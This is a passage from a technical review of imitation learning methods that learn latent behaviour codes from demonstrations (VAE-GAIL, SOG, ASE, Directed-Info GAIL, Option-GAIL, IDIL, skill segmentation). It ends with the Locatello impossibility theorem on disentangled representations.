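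This also discourages mixing. In the example with two obstacles, the policy that tossed a coin at each one had zero divergence from the experts under plain GAIL. Suppose the encoder gives the left-hand and right-hand drivers different codes. Under the left-hand code, the experts always pass on the left, while the coin-tossing policy does so half the time, which gives a divergence of about 0.22 nats in the choice of side. This result depends on the encoder, which stays fixed during the GAIL stage. If the encoder gives both drivers the same code, the discriminator cannot separate them.

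Wang and colleagues tested this on three simulated bodies. The VAE alone was enough for a robot arm reaching for different targets, and codes halfway between those of two demonstrations took the arm to places between their targets. They also trained 60 policies for a two-legged walker, with target speeds of −1, 0, 1 and 3 metres per second, and recorded 20 runs from each. The VAE alone could imitate some of these runs but did poorly overall. GAIL without a code blended the behaviours and produced much less variety. The combined method matched the speed of the demonstrations much more closely than the VAE, and a map of the codes showed clear clusters by speed. Runs with neighbouring codes also tended to have similar movement styles, even when their speeds differed.

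The hardest test used a humanoid with 62 degrees of freedom and 250 demonstrations from six controllers that imitated walking styles recorded from people, such as "drunk" and "old". The VAE imitated these demonstrations fairly well but was prone to falling, and the GAIL stage greatly reduced the falls. The encoder could produce a code from a demonstration it had not trained on, and the policy could use that code to imitate the demonstration. This is an advantage over InfoGAIL, although three of the five controllers in the evaluation used styles already in the training set.

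The evidence for what the codes mean is mostly these maps and videos. Wang and colleagues didn't use a score such as AMI to measure how well the codes match the known speeds or styles. A code of 20 or 30 numbers also doesn't divide the demonstrations into types, so anyone who wants to know how many styles there are still has to group the codes.

### Searching for the code

Vahabpour, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Imitation Learning via Self-Organizing Generative Models*, dropped the encoder altogether. Their method, SOG, tries out different codes on each demonstration and keeps the one with which the policy best reproduces the recorded actions:

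$$c^*=\arg\min_c\sum_t\big\|f(c,s_t)-a_t\big\|^2$$

where $f(c,s)$ is the action the policy predicts. The policy's weights then take a step that reduces the remaining error, and the search starts again. With a few discrete codes the method tries them all. With continuous codes it tries a random sample, and with many dimensions it searches a few at a time, because the number of samples needed would otherwise grow exponentially.

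In the earlier example of an obstacle in the road, a policy with two codes might start by steering −0.1 under code 1 and 0.2 under code 2. Experts who steer −1 get code 1 because it gives a squared error of 0.81, compared with 1.44 for code 2. Those who steer +1 get code 2. Training moves the two outputs to −1 and +1, which reduces the average loss to 0, compared with 1 for a policy that steers straight ahead.

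SOG works like k-means, which assigns each item to the nearest centre and then moves the centres. Vahabpour and colleagues show that SOG approximates maximum likelihood when the actions are spread very little around the prediction. If the spread is large, as with two drivers whose braking habits overlap, a demonstration may fit both codes almost equally well, but SOG still assigns it to only one.

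SOG penalises the collapse that gave *Q* a perfect score in Burn-InfoGAIL. In the example, giving every demonstration the same code leaves the loss at 1. A code therefore has to help explain the recorded actions, which is a better sign that the code is meaningful than predictability is. SOG can still favour the wrong differences, because squared error gives more weight to a large swing of the wheel than to a slight but consistent preference in braking.

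Like K-means, SOG can get stuck. If the policy starts at 2 under code 1 and 3 under code 2, code 1's output is closer to both groups of experts. That output moves to their average, 0, and code 2 remains unused. In a neural network the codes share weights, so code 2's output would move as well. Even so, Vahabpour and colleagues' guarantee that the loss converges doesn't mean it reaches its lowest value.

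The simplest version, SOG-BC, is behavioural cloning with one code for each trajectory. A second version, SOG-GAIL, adds GAIL's reward. Vahabpour and colleagues compared both with InfoGAIL and with VAE-GAIL, their name for Wang and colleagues' method. The table shows the average true reward, rounded, on the tasks with discrete modes.

| Task | SOG-BC | SOG-GAIL | InfoGAIL | VAE-GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
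| Three circles | 992 | 986 | 766 | 912 | 998 |
| Ant, two directions | 1165 | 1101 | 221 | −385 | 1069 |
| Ant, six directions | 1073 | 1023 | −15 | −573 | 1032 |
| HalfCheetah, two directions | 222 | 1533 | 484 | 84 | 1686 |
| Humanoid, six directions | 5996 | 5458 | 1334 | 2286 | 6207 |
| Walker, six speeds | 1915 | 1699 | 947 | 1184 | 1965 |
| Hopper, six speeds | 2222 | 2015 | 1217 | 1066 | 2230 |

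Ant, HalfCheetah and the others are simulated bodies that learn to move. Each mode has its own reward. Vahabpour and colleagues matched codes to modes in the way that gave the highest total reward, so a policy can score well only if its codes separate the modes and it performs each mode properly.

When a robot arm had to reach the same target as in a demonstration, SOG-BC succeeded every time, SOG-GAIL 97 per cent of the time and VAE-GAIL 18.6 per cent of the time. Vahabpour and colleagues gave no figure for InfoGAIL, which they treated as having no means of encoding a demonstration.

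The differences are too large to be noise, but they may partly reflect how well each method was set up. Li and colleagues, who introduced the circles task, found that InfoGAIL drew one kind of circle for each code, but in Vahabpour and colleagues' plots it failed to separate them. Vahabpour and colleagues compared the methods with some care, using the same network designs for all of them and trying a range of weights for InfoGAIL's information term. However, they reported results from the training iteration with the highest true reward, which an imitator normally can't see. Choosing when to stop is a large part of the difficulty with adversarial methods, because their performance can rise and fall during training.

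Although SOG finds the code, the policy still benefits from training in the simulator. SOG-BC's scores come from undisturbed runs. When Vahabpour and colleagues switched the Ant's code mid-run, so that it had to turn sharply, the Ant often toppled over under the SOG-BC policy but managed all six directions under the SOG-GAIL policy. In several tasks, giving more weight to the cloning part also did more harm when a fifth of the actions were random.

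### From driving to animated characters

Computer animation uses both ways of obtaining a code, the random draw and the encoder. *ASE* (adversarial skill embeddings; Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2022) trained a simulated humanoid with a sword and shield on 187 unlabeled motion clips from human actors, about 30 minutes in total, showing walking, running and gladiator moves. The clips record only the body's successive positions and speeds, not its actions, so the discriminator compares pairs of consecutive states.

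The policy's reward has the same form as InfoGAIL's, except that the inference network, here called *q*, also takes pairs of states as input. The code is a random point on a high-dimensional sphere. Up to a constant, $\log q$ is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the true code and the one *q* predicts, so the code's reward falls smoothly as the prediction gets worse.

Peng and colleagues made two changes to stop the policy from ignoring its code. They draw a new code several times within an episode, because a policy that always keeps one code may learn to follow only the first. They also add a penalty

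$$\left(\frac{D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s,c_1),\,\pi(\cdot\mid s,c_2)\big)}{d(c_1,c_2)}-1\right)^2$$

where the distance *d* runs from 0 for identical codes to 1 for opposite ones. The penalty is lowest when the difference in behaviour equals the distance between the codes, so similar codes should give similar actions.

To check for mode collapse, they generated 1,000 runs from random codes and matched each to the clip it most resembled. The runs covered the clips fairly evenly. When they removed both the information term and the penalty, a large share of the runs matched a single clip of the character standing idle. They also trained controllers that choose codes to complete a task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for knocking over a target with the sword was 0.82 with the full method, 0.80 without the penalty, 0.50 without the information term and 0.21 without either. So most of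 the benefit came from the information term, which ASE shares with InfoGAIL. Controllers trained from scratch scored higher on four of the five tasks, but often by moving unnaturally.

This is stronger evidence than the earlier humanoid experiments gave that the method can handle many behaviours at once, and the recordings come from people. Training took about ten years of simulated experience, or ten days on one graphics processor. But as in those experiments, the behaviours are mostly different actions, such as a sword swing and a shield bash.

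Like InfoGAIL, ASE isn't designed to find the code for a particular recording. *CALM* (Tessler, Kasten and colleagues, 2023) adds an encoder for recorded motion and trains it together with the policy. A user can then direct the character with demonstrations, for example to crouch-walk to a target, kick it and celebrate. According to *PhysicsFC* (2025), which uses CALM for a simulated football player with a code of 64 numbers, the discriminator also receives the code. Wang and colleagues' method is arranged in much the same way, except that they trained the encoder beforehand.

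Both approaches remain in use. *MimicKit* (2025), a software framework for motion imitation, includes ASE among its standard methods. *Learning Martial Arts Motion Skills for Animating Opponents in VR Sparring Games* (2026) extends ASE to virtual opponents that strike and dodge. Separate controllers select and adapt the learned skills in response to moving targets and incoming blows, so the opponents can fight without following a demonstration.

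## How is structure within a single demonstration found?

A person who moves a block from a table to a shelf reaches for it, grasps it and then places it. When the hand is at the block, the right movement is to close the fingers if the block hasn't been grasped yet and to lift if it has. InfoGAIL's single code could separate a hurried person from a careful one, but it has the same value before and after the grasp, so the policy can't use it to identify the current stage.

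Sharma, Sharma and colleagues (2018) isolate the problem in *Directed-Info GAIL* with a simple test called Circle-World. An agent draws a circle clockwise and then retraces it anticlockwise. It observes only its position, so at every point on the circle the recording contains two actions in opposite directions. Averaging them fails, as it did for the car facing an obstacle. But here both actions come from the same recording, so a single code for the whole recording cannot separate them.

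### Options

Reinforcement learning has an older way to describe behaviour that proceeds in stages, called options. Each option has a sub-policy $\pi(a\mid s,c)$, which chooses the actions while the option is active, and a termination rule $\beta_c(s)$, the probability that the option ends in state *s*. When it ends, a higher-level policy $\pi_O(c\mid s)$ picks the next one. Jing, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Option-Aware Hierarchical Imitation Learning*, combine ending and choosing into one rule that runs at every step:

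$$\pi_H(c_t\mid s_t,c_{t-1})=\beta_{c_{t-1}}(s_t)\,\pi_O(c_t\mid s_t)+\big(1-\beta_{c_{t-1}}(s_t)\big)\,\mathbf{1}[c_t=c_{t-1}]$$

The last factor is 1 if the code stays the same and 0 otherwise. This form assumes that any option can start in any state and that an option never restarts immediately after it ends. While the hand is far from the block, "reach" might end with probability 0.02 at each step, so it would last 50 steps on average. Once the fingers are around the block, that probability might be 0.9.

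The recordings contain only states and actions, so a learner has to work out the sub-policies and the moments of switching together.

### Why the future causes trouble

Directed-Info GAIL gives the policy a sequence of codes, $c_1,\dots,c_T$, in place of InfoGAIL's single code. The obvious next step would be to reward mutual information between the whole sequence and the trajectory:

$$I(c;\tau)=H(c)-\sum_t H(c_t\mid c_{1:t-1},\tau_{1:T})$$

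An inference network for this quantity needs the complete trajectory to infer the code at step *t*. In InfoGAIL that would be acceptable, because the algorithm draws the code at the start and uses the network only in training. Here the network must also choose the next code while the robot is moving, when the rest of the trajectory hasn't happened yet.

Sharma and colleagues therefore use directed information, which conditions each code only on the past:

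$$I(\tau\to c)=H(c)-\sum_t H(c_t\mid c_{1:t-1},\tau_{1:t})$$

where $\tau_{1:t}$ contains the states up to $s_t$ and the actions before it. The only change is that the trajectory now stops at *t* instead of *T*. Since extra evidence cannot raise entropy on average, directed information is never larger than mutual information.

Suppose a person puts blocks into a left or right bin equally often, and the code for the last stage is "place left" or "place right". If the block's colour determines the bin, the code can be predicted from the state before the arm moves, and the mutual information and directed information are both 1 bit. If the person chooses at random, the mutual information is still 1 bit because the code can be inferred from the arm's movement afterwards, but the directed information is zero because nothing in the past predicts the choice.

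Directed information thus favours switches that a controller could make from what it has already observed. This suits a robot that has to run on its own, but it works much less well for free choices between equally good strategies, which InfoGAIL was designed to find.

As with InfoGAIL, an inference network *q* gives a lower bound:

$$L_1(\pi,q)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\log q(c_t\mid c_{1:t-1},\tau_{1:t})\Big]+H(c)\;\le\;I(\tau\to c)$$

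### Two stages of training

Computing this bound requires plausible sequences of codes. InfoGAIL can draw its one code at random, but a random sequence might tell the robot to place the block before grasping it. Sharma and colleagues get their sequences from the recordings by first training a variational autoencoder. Its encoder takes the current state and the previous code and produces the current code. Its decoder takes the current state and code and predicts the action. In terms of these inputs, training minimises

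$$-\sum_t\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t,c_t)\big]+\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(c_t\mid s_t,c_{t-1})\,\|\,p(c_t\mid c_{1:t-1})\big)$$

The encoder never receives the action that the decoder has to predict, so the only information a code can add to the current state comes from earlier states. In Circle-World, the code has to record which lap the agent is on.

The second stage is adversarial. The encoder labels the recordings, and the policy runs in the simulator with the resulting sequences of codes. The policy then improves by reinforcement learning on the reward

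$$-\log D(s_t,a_t)+\lambda_1\log q(c_t\mid c_{1:t-1},\tau_{1:t})$$

plus GAIL's usual entropy bonus. The weight $\lambda_1$ was between 0.001 and 0.1, depending on the task. The formula looks like InfoGAIL's, but Sharma and colleagues hold *q* fixed at this stage, which changes its effect. The policy can no longer earn the second term by inventing a recognisable behaviour that *q* then learns to recognise. It has to reach states in which the encoder would choose the code assigned to that step.

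Fixing *q* also means the second stage can improve the movements but not the segmentation. If the encoder starts "grasp" too early, the second stage cannot correct that boundary.

### Navigation, hopping and walking

An agent starts at a random place in a 15 by 11 grid divided into four rooms and takes the shortest path to an apple in one of the rooms. Sharma and colleagues allowed four code values. One code took the agent from the top-left room to the bottom-right and from the top-right room to the bottom-left, and another did the reverse. The encoder switched between codes on the way to an apple, so the codes stood for directions of travel that several routes could share.

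In Circle-World, a penalty on switching between codes helped the two codes come to represent clockwise and anticlockwise drawing. Reversing the learned order of the codes then made the agent draw the anticlockwise circle first, which no demonstration had shown. A single policy for the whole task doesn't allow this kind of reordering.

The codes changed roughly in time with the gait of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and of the two-legged Walker. They corresponded to phases such as jumping, being in mid-air and landing. The table gives average returns (total true reward per episode) with standard deviations over 300 episodes.

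| Task | Autoencoder alone | GAIL | Directed-Info GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −143 ± 96 | −121 ± 94 | −125 ± 104 |
| Inverted pendulum | 219 ± 8 | 1000 ± 15 | 1000 ± 15 |
| Hopper | 499 ± 86 | 3623 ± 51 | 3662 ± 22 |
| Walker | 1550 ± 794 | 4858 ± 302 | 5084 ± 356 |

The autoencoder's low scores on the last three tasks are consistent with compounding errors, which the adversarial stage avoids. But GAIL does about as well without any codes, so finding the phases of a hop did little or nothing to improve hopping. The small leads over GAIL are not evidence of an improvement, because the standard deviations measure variation between episodes and don't show how much a second training run would differ. The experts in these two tasks were policies trained by reinforcement learning, so the phases are those of a machine's gait rather than a person's.

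### A good segmentation and a failed grasp

Sharma and colleagues also tried a task close to the opening example, in which a simulated robot arm picks up an object and carries it to a target, with both positions chosen at random. From 500 demonstrations, their method correctly separated picking from placing. But the trained policy failed at the task because the arm reached the object and could not grasp it, despite repeated attempts. A policy trained with plain GAIL failed in the same way.

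They then added a supervised loss, the squared distance between the policy's action and the expert's in states from the recordings. Average returns, where closer to zero is better, rose from −11.7 to −9.5 for Directed-Info GAIL and from −13.3 to −12.1 for GAIL, with standard deviations of about 5 to 6 between episodes. With the added loss, the arm trained with Directed-Info GAIL now succeeded much more often in the videos than the one trained with GAIL. They argue that the returns understate this difference, because the reward function penalises a good grasp followed by a wrong movement more than a failed grasp. They don't report success rates, which would measure the difference directly.

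A sensible segmentation therefore doesn't imply a competent policy. An encoder can separate picking from placing using only coarse features of states the expert has already reached, such as whether the object has left the table. But to grasp the object, a policy has to close the gripper at the right place and time in states it reaches by itself. The codes may still have helped once the arm had learned to grasp. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the codes let the policy distinguish the very similar states just before and just after the gripper closes.

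### Matching the options as well as the actions

The discriminator in Directed-Info GAIL compares states and actions but not codes. Jing and colleagues show why this leaves a gap. Two policies built from options can visit every state-action pair equally often and still switch options differently, just as the maze runners who changed sides had the same frequencies as those who didn't. Their method, Option-GAIL, matches a larger table:

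$$\rho(s,a,c,c')=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\big[s_t=s,\,a_t=a,\,c_t=c,\,c_{t-1}=c'\big]\Big]$$

Each valid table of this kind provably corresponds to exactly one pair of high-level and low-level policies. The discriminator therefore receives the current and previous options along with the state and action.

Since the recordings don't include options, the algorithm alternates between two steps. It first labels each recording with the sequence of options that is most probable under the current policy. It then treats those labels as correct and trains both levels of the policy against the discriminator. The labelling uses the Viterbi algorithm, which keeps the best score for each option at each step:

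$$\hat\alpha_t(c_t)=\max_{c_{t-1}}\Big[\hat\alpha_{t-1}(c_{t-1})+\log\pi_H(c_t\mid s_t,c_{t-1})\Big]+\log\pi_L(a_t\mid s_t,c_t)$$

where $\pi_L$ is the sub-policy. For 1,000 steps and four options, this takes about 16,000 comparisons, while the number of possible sequences is $4^{1000}$.

The switching term keeps a single odd action from creating a new segment. Suppose there are three options, each of which ends with probability 0.02 and is equally likely to lead to either of the others. Switching from "reach" to "grasp" and back lowers the log-probability by about 9.2 nats compared with staying in "reach". Each frame whose action is ten times as probable under "grasp" as under "reach" adds back only 2.3 nats, so it takes four such frames in a row to make switching more probable than staying.

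Viterbi labelling uses the whole recording, including what comes after step *t*. This is harmless because it labels only finished recordings, and the policy chooses options from the current state and the previous option. Option-GAIL therefore does not need directed information to keep the policy from depending on future steps.

Jing and colleagues compared it with several alternatives. In the AntPush task, a four-legged robot has to push an obstacle aside to enter a room, and in Microwave, a robot arm closes an oven door. The table gives the average of the best returns during training.

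| Policy | Hopper | Walker | AntPush | Microwave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 535 | 2788 | 54.8 | 39.1 |
| Cloning with options | 971 | 3094 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Options, but a discriminator without them | 3697 | 3688 | 20.5 | 57.0 |
| Option-GAIL | 3700 | 4837 | 95.0 | 100.7 |
| Demonstrations | 3656 | 5006 | 116.6 | 149.7 |

The third row isolates the effect of showing options to the discriminator. This made no difference on Hopper, where having options at all was enough, but it made a large difference on AntPush. When the discriminator didn't see the options, those the policy used also disagreed with those inferred for the expert.

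Jing and colleagues report a return of 535 for GAIL on Hopper, while Sharma and colleagues report 3623, probably because the former used 1,000 time steps of expert data and the latter used 50 expert trajectories. Returns from the two papers therefore can't be used to rank their methods. Jing and colleagues did test a version of their own method that, like Directed-Info GAIL, learns the switching first and then holds it fixed. This version learned less well on Walker, which supports training both levels together, though it is only an imitation of the older method. *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (Chen, Lan and Aggarwal, 2022) later combined the two ideas by adding directed information to an adversarial method that trains options jointly.

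### Intentions that change

People also change their minds during a task. *IDIL* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2024) treats the code as the demonstrator's current intent, such as which box to fetch next. It learns a policy for each intent and a rule for how intents change with the situation. It labels the recordings in the same way as Option-GAIL but replaces the discriminator with IQ-Learn, which learns one function for the long-term value of each action and derives the policy from it.

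In one set of tests, a scripted expert visits several landmarks in any order. With three landmarks, IDIL scored 20.6 on average, close to the expert's 22.3. IQ-Learn without intents scored 6.1 and varied widely between runs, and Option-GAIL scored −11.3. With five landmarks, IDIL scored 27.9, well below the expert's 40.1. Structure matters in these tests because experts at the same spot can head in opposite directions.

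Codes mattered less on other tasks. Seo and Unhelkar reused Jing and colleagues' AntPush demonstrations, on which Option-GAIL scored 98.9 and IQ-Learn, which uses no codes, scored 116.6, matching the expert. Some of Option-GAIL's gain over GAIL may therefore have come from compensating for a weak training method.

The most relevant test uses 66 demonstrations by people working with a robot to carry boxes to a truck. The people earned an average reward of −67.6, IDIL −68.3 and IQ-Learn −65.6, so IQ-Learn lost no reward by ignoring the person's intent. However, a policy without intents can't infer what a person is about to do. On test recordings, IDIL identified the intent correctly in 60 per cent of time steps, compared with 38 per cent for Option-GAIL and about 20 per cent by chance. For this test, both methods had received the true intents for a fifth of the trajectories. Both also need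 a finite list of intents in advance.

A score of 60 per cent is well above chance, but different kinds of error could produce it. If each intent lasts ten steps, the algorithm scores about 60 per cent whether it detects every change four steps late or gets four segments in ten completely wrong. For a robot that has to hand somebody a box, the delay would probably be less of a problem than the wrong segments.

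### Where one segment ends

To tell these errors apart, one can score the boundaries themselves. A predicted boundary counts as correct if it lies within a set tolerance of a marked one. Precision is the share of predicted boundaries that are correct, recall is the share of marked boundaries that the method finds, and the F1 score combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

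If a person marks two boundaries and an algorithm predicts four, including those two, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. These scores depend heavily on the tolerance, which is how far a predicted boundary can be from a marked one and still count as a match. With a wide tolerance, even randomly placed boundaries can score well.

Recent methods use different signals to find boundaries between skills or actions. *Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations* (2025) places them where a model suddenly gets worse at predicting the next action. This assumes that people stick with a skill for a while, act predictably during it, and begin the next skill with an action that would have been unlikely during the previous one. In *From Observation to Action*, Zhang, Schwertfeger and Kleiner (2025) encode the motion of tracked points in video of people, including video of motor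 assembly, and end a segment when the code stops changing much from frame to frame. If a worker reaches and grasps in one smooth movement, this rule may not separate the two.

*Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (Zhu, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2026) also splits demonstrations where prediction error jumps, then merges neighbouring segments that look alike. Finally, it forces all demonstrations of a task to have the same sequence of skills. This makes the segments tidy but removes differences in order, such as when some people fetch the cup before the plate and others do the opposite.

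Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery*, give detailed scores for a method that uses only images, not actions. It assigns each frame to one of *K* skills by visual similarity and penalizes giving nearby frames different skills. They tested it on Minecraft and on Craftax, a simplified two-dimensional relative, with 500 recordings for each task. Their F1 score counts a segment as found if it overlaps the true one by more than half. The last column is the average overlap for each skill, which is the number of frames with both labels divided by the number with either. All scores are percentages.

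| Task | Skills | F1, skills named per recording | F1, one naming for all | Overlap, one naming for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax, stone pickaxe in a fixed order | 5 | 83 | 82 | 65 |
| Minecraft, skills grouped | 14 | 64 | 53 | 33 |
| Minecraft, all skills | 44 | 55 | 18 | 12 |

On the full Minecraft task, the method finds about half the segments when its codes are matched to skills separately for each recording. With a single matching for all 500 recordings, F1 drops to 18 per cent, so the same code often stands for different skills in different recordings. Two older methods scored lower still on Minecraft, even though they were given the actions and the correct order of subtasks. They did better on the simplest Craftax task.

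These scores measure agreement with boundaries marked by a program, not by people. A planning algorithm and a trained model produced the demonstrations, and the program marked the skills using changes in the player's inventory and records of interactions. It can detect the moment a log enters the inventory, but a person would also have to decide when walking towards a tree becomes gathering wood, and two people might well disagree.

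Even a rough segmentation can be useful. Harvey and colleagues used behavioural cloning, which did require the recorded actions, to train a sub-policy for each of the grouped Minecraft skills. A reinforcement learner that chose among these skills and their combinations collected a log in half of its attempts. It always succeeded when the skills were based on the program's own labels, and failed when it had no skills to choose from.

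## Can demonstrations alone determine what a code means?

Suppose drivers overtake in four equally common ways: left and fast, left and slow, right and fast, right and slow. Every drive starts from the same state, and in the first frame the driver steers to one side and either accelerates or brakes. From then on, each kind of drive has its own combination of position and speed, so no two kinds ever share a state-action pair. An InfoGAIL policy receives a code with two equally likely values. For the code to carry its full 1 bit, each value must cover exactly two of the four behaviours, and there are three ways to pair them.

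| Grouping | Code 1 | Code 2 | Information (bits) | AMI with side | AMI with speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By side | Left-fast, left-slow | Right-fast, right-slow | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| By speed | Left-fast, right-fast | Left-slow, right-slow | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| By neither | Left-fast, right-slow | Left-slow, right-fast | 1 | 0 | 0 |

InfoGAIL's objective gives all three groupings the same value. The two codes together always produce each behaviour a quarter of the time, so the average occupancy measure equals the experts'. Every state-action pair occurs under only one code, so the inference network *Q* can identify the code with certainty, and the bound on the information reaches its maximum of $\ln 2$ nats. The entropy bonus is also the same, since in each grouping the policy's only random choice is between two equally likely first actions.

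This would matter less if some of the groupings were impossible to produce, but a policy exists for each of them. A table of frequencies is a valid occupancy measure if the visits to each state equal the visits that start there plus those that arrive from elsewhere:

$$\sum_a\rho(s,a)=p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a')$$

Here $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $P$ gives the environment's transition probabilities. The condition is linear, so if two measures satisfy it, their average does too. Code 1's occupancy measure can therefore be the average of any two behaviours' measures, and some policy produces that average. In the example, that policy chooses between the two behaviours with equal probability in the first frame and then continues with its choice, because no other behaviour visits the states that follow.

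Each drive here follows a single behaviour from beginning to end, unlike the runs in the maze. A discriminator or inference network that processed whole drives would therefore not break the tie, and neither would more recordings. More traits make the problem worse. Three independent two-way traits give eight behaviours, which can be split evenly in 35 ways, and only three of those splits follow a single trait. With four traits, only four of the 6,435 even splits follow a single trait.

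This problem is deeper than the arbitrary naming of codes, because renaming codes cannot turn a grouping by speed into a grouping by side. Li and colleagues note that the colours in their plot of the three circles "are not identifiable", since nothing determines which code value produces which circle. That is harmless because each circle has its own code, and anyone can rename the codes afterwards.

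### What the policy network adds

The argument so far assumes a policy that can represent any distribution over actions, but real networks are more restricted. Li and colleagues' fixed-width Gaussian policy has only one peak. Let steering be −1 for left and +1 for right, and let the pedal be +0.5 for accelerating and −0.5 for braking. When a code covers two behaviours, squared error in the first frame is lowest when the peak is at the average of their two actions.

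| Grouping | Steering | Pedal | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| By side | −1 or +1, depending on the code | 0 | 0.25 |
| By speed | 0 | −0.5 or +0.5, depending on the code | 1 |
| By neither | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |

Grouping by side is now clearly the best. With it, the car pulls out at a medium speed, whereas under the other two groupings it drives straight at the car ahead. InfoGAIL doesn't minimise squared error, but its discriminator also penalises actions that no expert takes, and the reward that Li and colleagues added favours avoiding collisions. Both should push the code towards representing the side on which the car passes. This may partly explain why InfoGAIL did so well on the overtaking recordings.

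In that case, though, the code's meaning comes partly from the architecture. A fixed-width Gaussian measures each error relative to its width. If the width for the pedal were a quarter of the width for steering, an error of 0.5 on the pedal would count as much as an error of 2 in steering. With the same recordings, the scores would then be 4 for grouping by side, 1 for grouping by speed and 5 for neither, so the code would come to represent speed.

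If a policy's action distribution can have several peaks, as in a diffusion policy, different ways of assigning codes can again fit the demonstrations equally well. A more flexible policy imitates better but gives less reason to expect its codes to separate what a person would separate.

The inference network's architecture also affects which grouping it learns. If its inputs are position and speed, a linear classifier can learn to group demonstrations by side or by speed. It can't learn the grouping that puts left-fast with right-slow, because no straight line separates those two from the other two. A deeper network can, though perhaps later in training. This bias makes the least natural grouping less likely, but it doesn't help decide between side and speed.

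Sharma and colleagues found this kind of ambiguity in Circle-World, where the clockwise and anticlockwise passes through each point need different codes. The obvious solution is one code for each lap, but the encoder can also change code halfway round. If the first lap gets code A for its first half and code B for its second, the return lap can also get A and then B, because it covers the two halves in reverse order. Each combination of position and code still has only one direction.

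When Sharma and colleagues trained their encoder without further constraints, its codes marked semicircles. They then added a penalty on switching,

$$L_s=\sum_t\left[1-\frac{c_{t-1}\cdot c_t}{\max(\lVert c_{t-1}\rVert,\lVert c_t\rVert)}\right]$$

where each code is a vector with a 1 in one place and 0 elsewhere. Each term is then 0 if the code stays the same and 1 if it changes. The labelling A, B, A, B costs 3 and one code per lap costs 1. With the penalty, the codes marked clockwise and anticlockwise drawing.

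Sharma and colleagues call the semicircles "a valid solution" and describe the penalty as a prior that steers the codes towards human notions of a subtask. This description is fair, and it implies that the demonstrations alone did not determine what the codes meant. The demonstrations were the same both times, so the preference for whole circles came from the researchers. Assuming that subtasks change rarely is reasonable for many tasks, but wrong for one in which a person alternates quickly between two activities.

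### An impossibility theorem

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that the problem arises more generally. They studied models that represent an image as a code of several numbers. The code is disentangled if each number controls one factor of variation, such as an object's size or position, and entangled if changing one number changes several.

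Let the code $z$ have $d>1$ parts that are independent of each other, with density $p(z)=\prod_i p(z_i)$. The theorem states that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions *f* for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as *z*, while every part of $f(z)$ depends on every part of *z*:

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j}\neq0\quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

almost everywhere. If one model generates the data from *z*, a second model can generate the same data from $f(z)$ by undoing *f* first. A learner that receives only the data can't tell which model is the true one. Any code it finds that is disentangled for one of them is entangled for the other.

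The proof constructs *f* in steps. A function *g* replaces each part of the code by its rank between 0 and 1, which makes it uniformly distributed. A function *h* then stretches each part into a standard Gaussian. The result is a cloud of points with the same shape in every direction, so rotating or reflecting it with a matrix *A* leaves its distribution unchanged. Reversing the two earlier steps returns the points to the original distribution:

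$$f=g^{-1}\circ h^{-1}\circ A\circ h\circ g$$

If *A* has no zero entries, every output depends on every input. There are infinitely many such matrices, which gives infinitely many functions.

In the driving example, suppose $z_1$ sets how fast a person drives and $z_2$ how far to the left, both with standard Gaussian distributions. Define

$$z_1'=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad z_2'=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

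The new codes are also independent standard Gaussians. A policy that receives them can recover the old ones and drive exactly as before, but increasing $z_1'$ alone makes the car go both faster and further left.

Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility that disentanglement can work in practice, because real data and real networks have structure that may favour one solution. To find out how much this helps, they trained more than 12,000 models. They used six variants of the variational autoencoder designed to encourage disentanglement, and seven image datasets whose true factors were known. They trained each variant at six regularisation strengths on every dataset, using 50 random seeds for each combination. The seeds set the network's initial weights and the other random choices in training.

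They then tried to predict each model's disentanglement score from how it was trained. The choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in the scores on average. Method and strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A model with a poor setting and a good seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and a bad seed.

A user without labels also had no reliable way to find the good runs. Measures that need no labels, such as how well the model reconstructs its images, showed no consistent relation to disentanglement. Settings chosen on one set of images did at least as well as a random choice in 80.7 per cent of trials when tested on the same images with the same score and a new seed. This fell to 59.3 per cent on different images, and to 54.9 per cent when the score was different too, little better than chance. The longer version of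 the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that what counts as disentangled can depend on the score.

### What carries over to behaviour codes

The theorem applies to imitation when the code is continuous and has several independent parts. Given a policy $\pi(a\mid s,z)$, the policy $\pi'(a\mid s,z')=\pi(a\mid s,f^{-1}(z'))$ produces the same drives. InfoGAIL's reward for recognisable codes doesn't distinguish between $z$ and $z'$, because a one-to-one function leaves mutual information unchanged, so $I(f(z);\tau)=I(z;\tau)$. The theorem covers only codes with independent parts, but Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for others. In ASE, the method for animated characters, the code is a random point on a sphere. Rotating the sphere doesn't change the distribution of its points, so there is no reason for any one coordinate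 to control anything in particular.

The proof relies on rotating a continuous code, so it does not apply to discrete codes, which can be rearranged in only a finite number of ways. If every behaviour has its own code value and all the values are equally likely, the only remaining ambiguity is which value labels which behaviour. The theorem therefore does not undermine the experiments on circles or walking robots, where the number of codes matched the number of experts.

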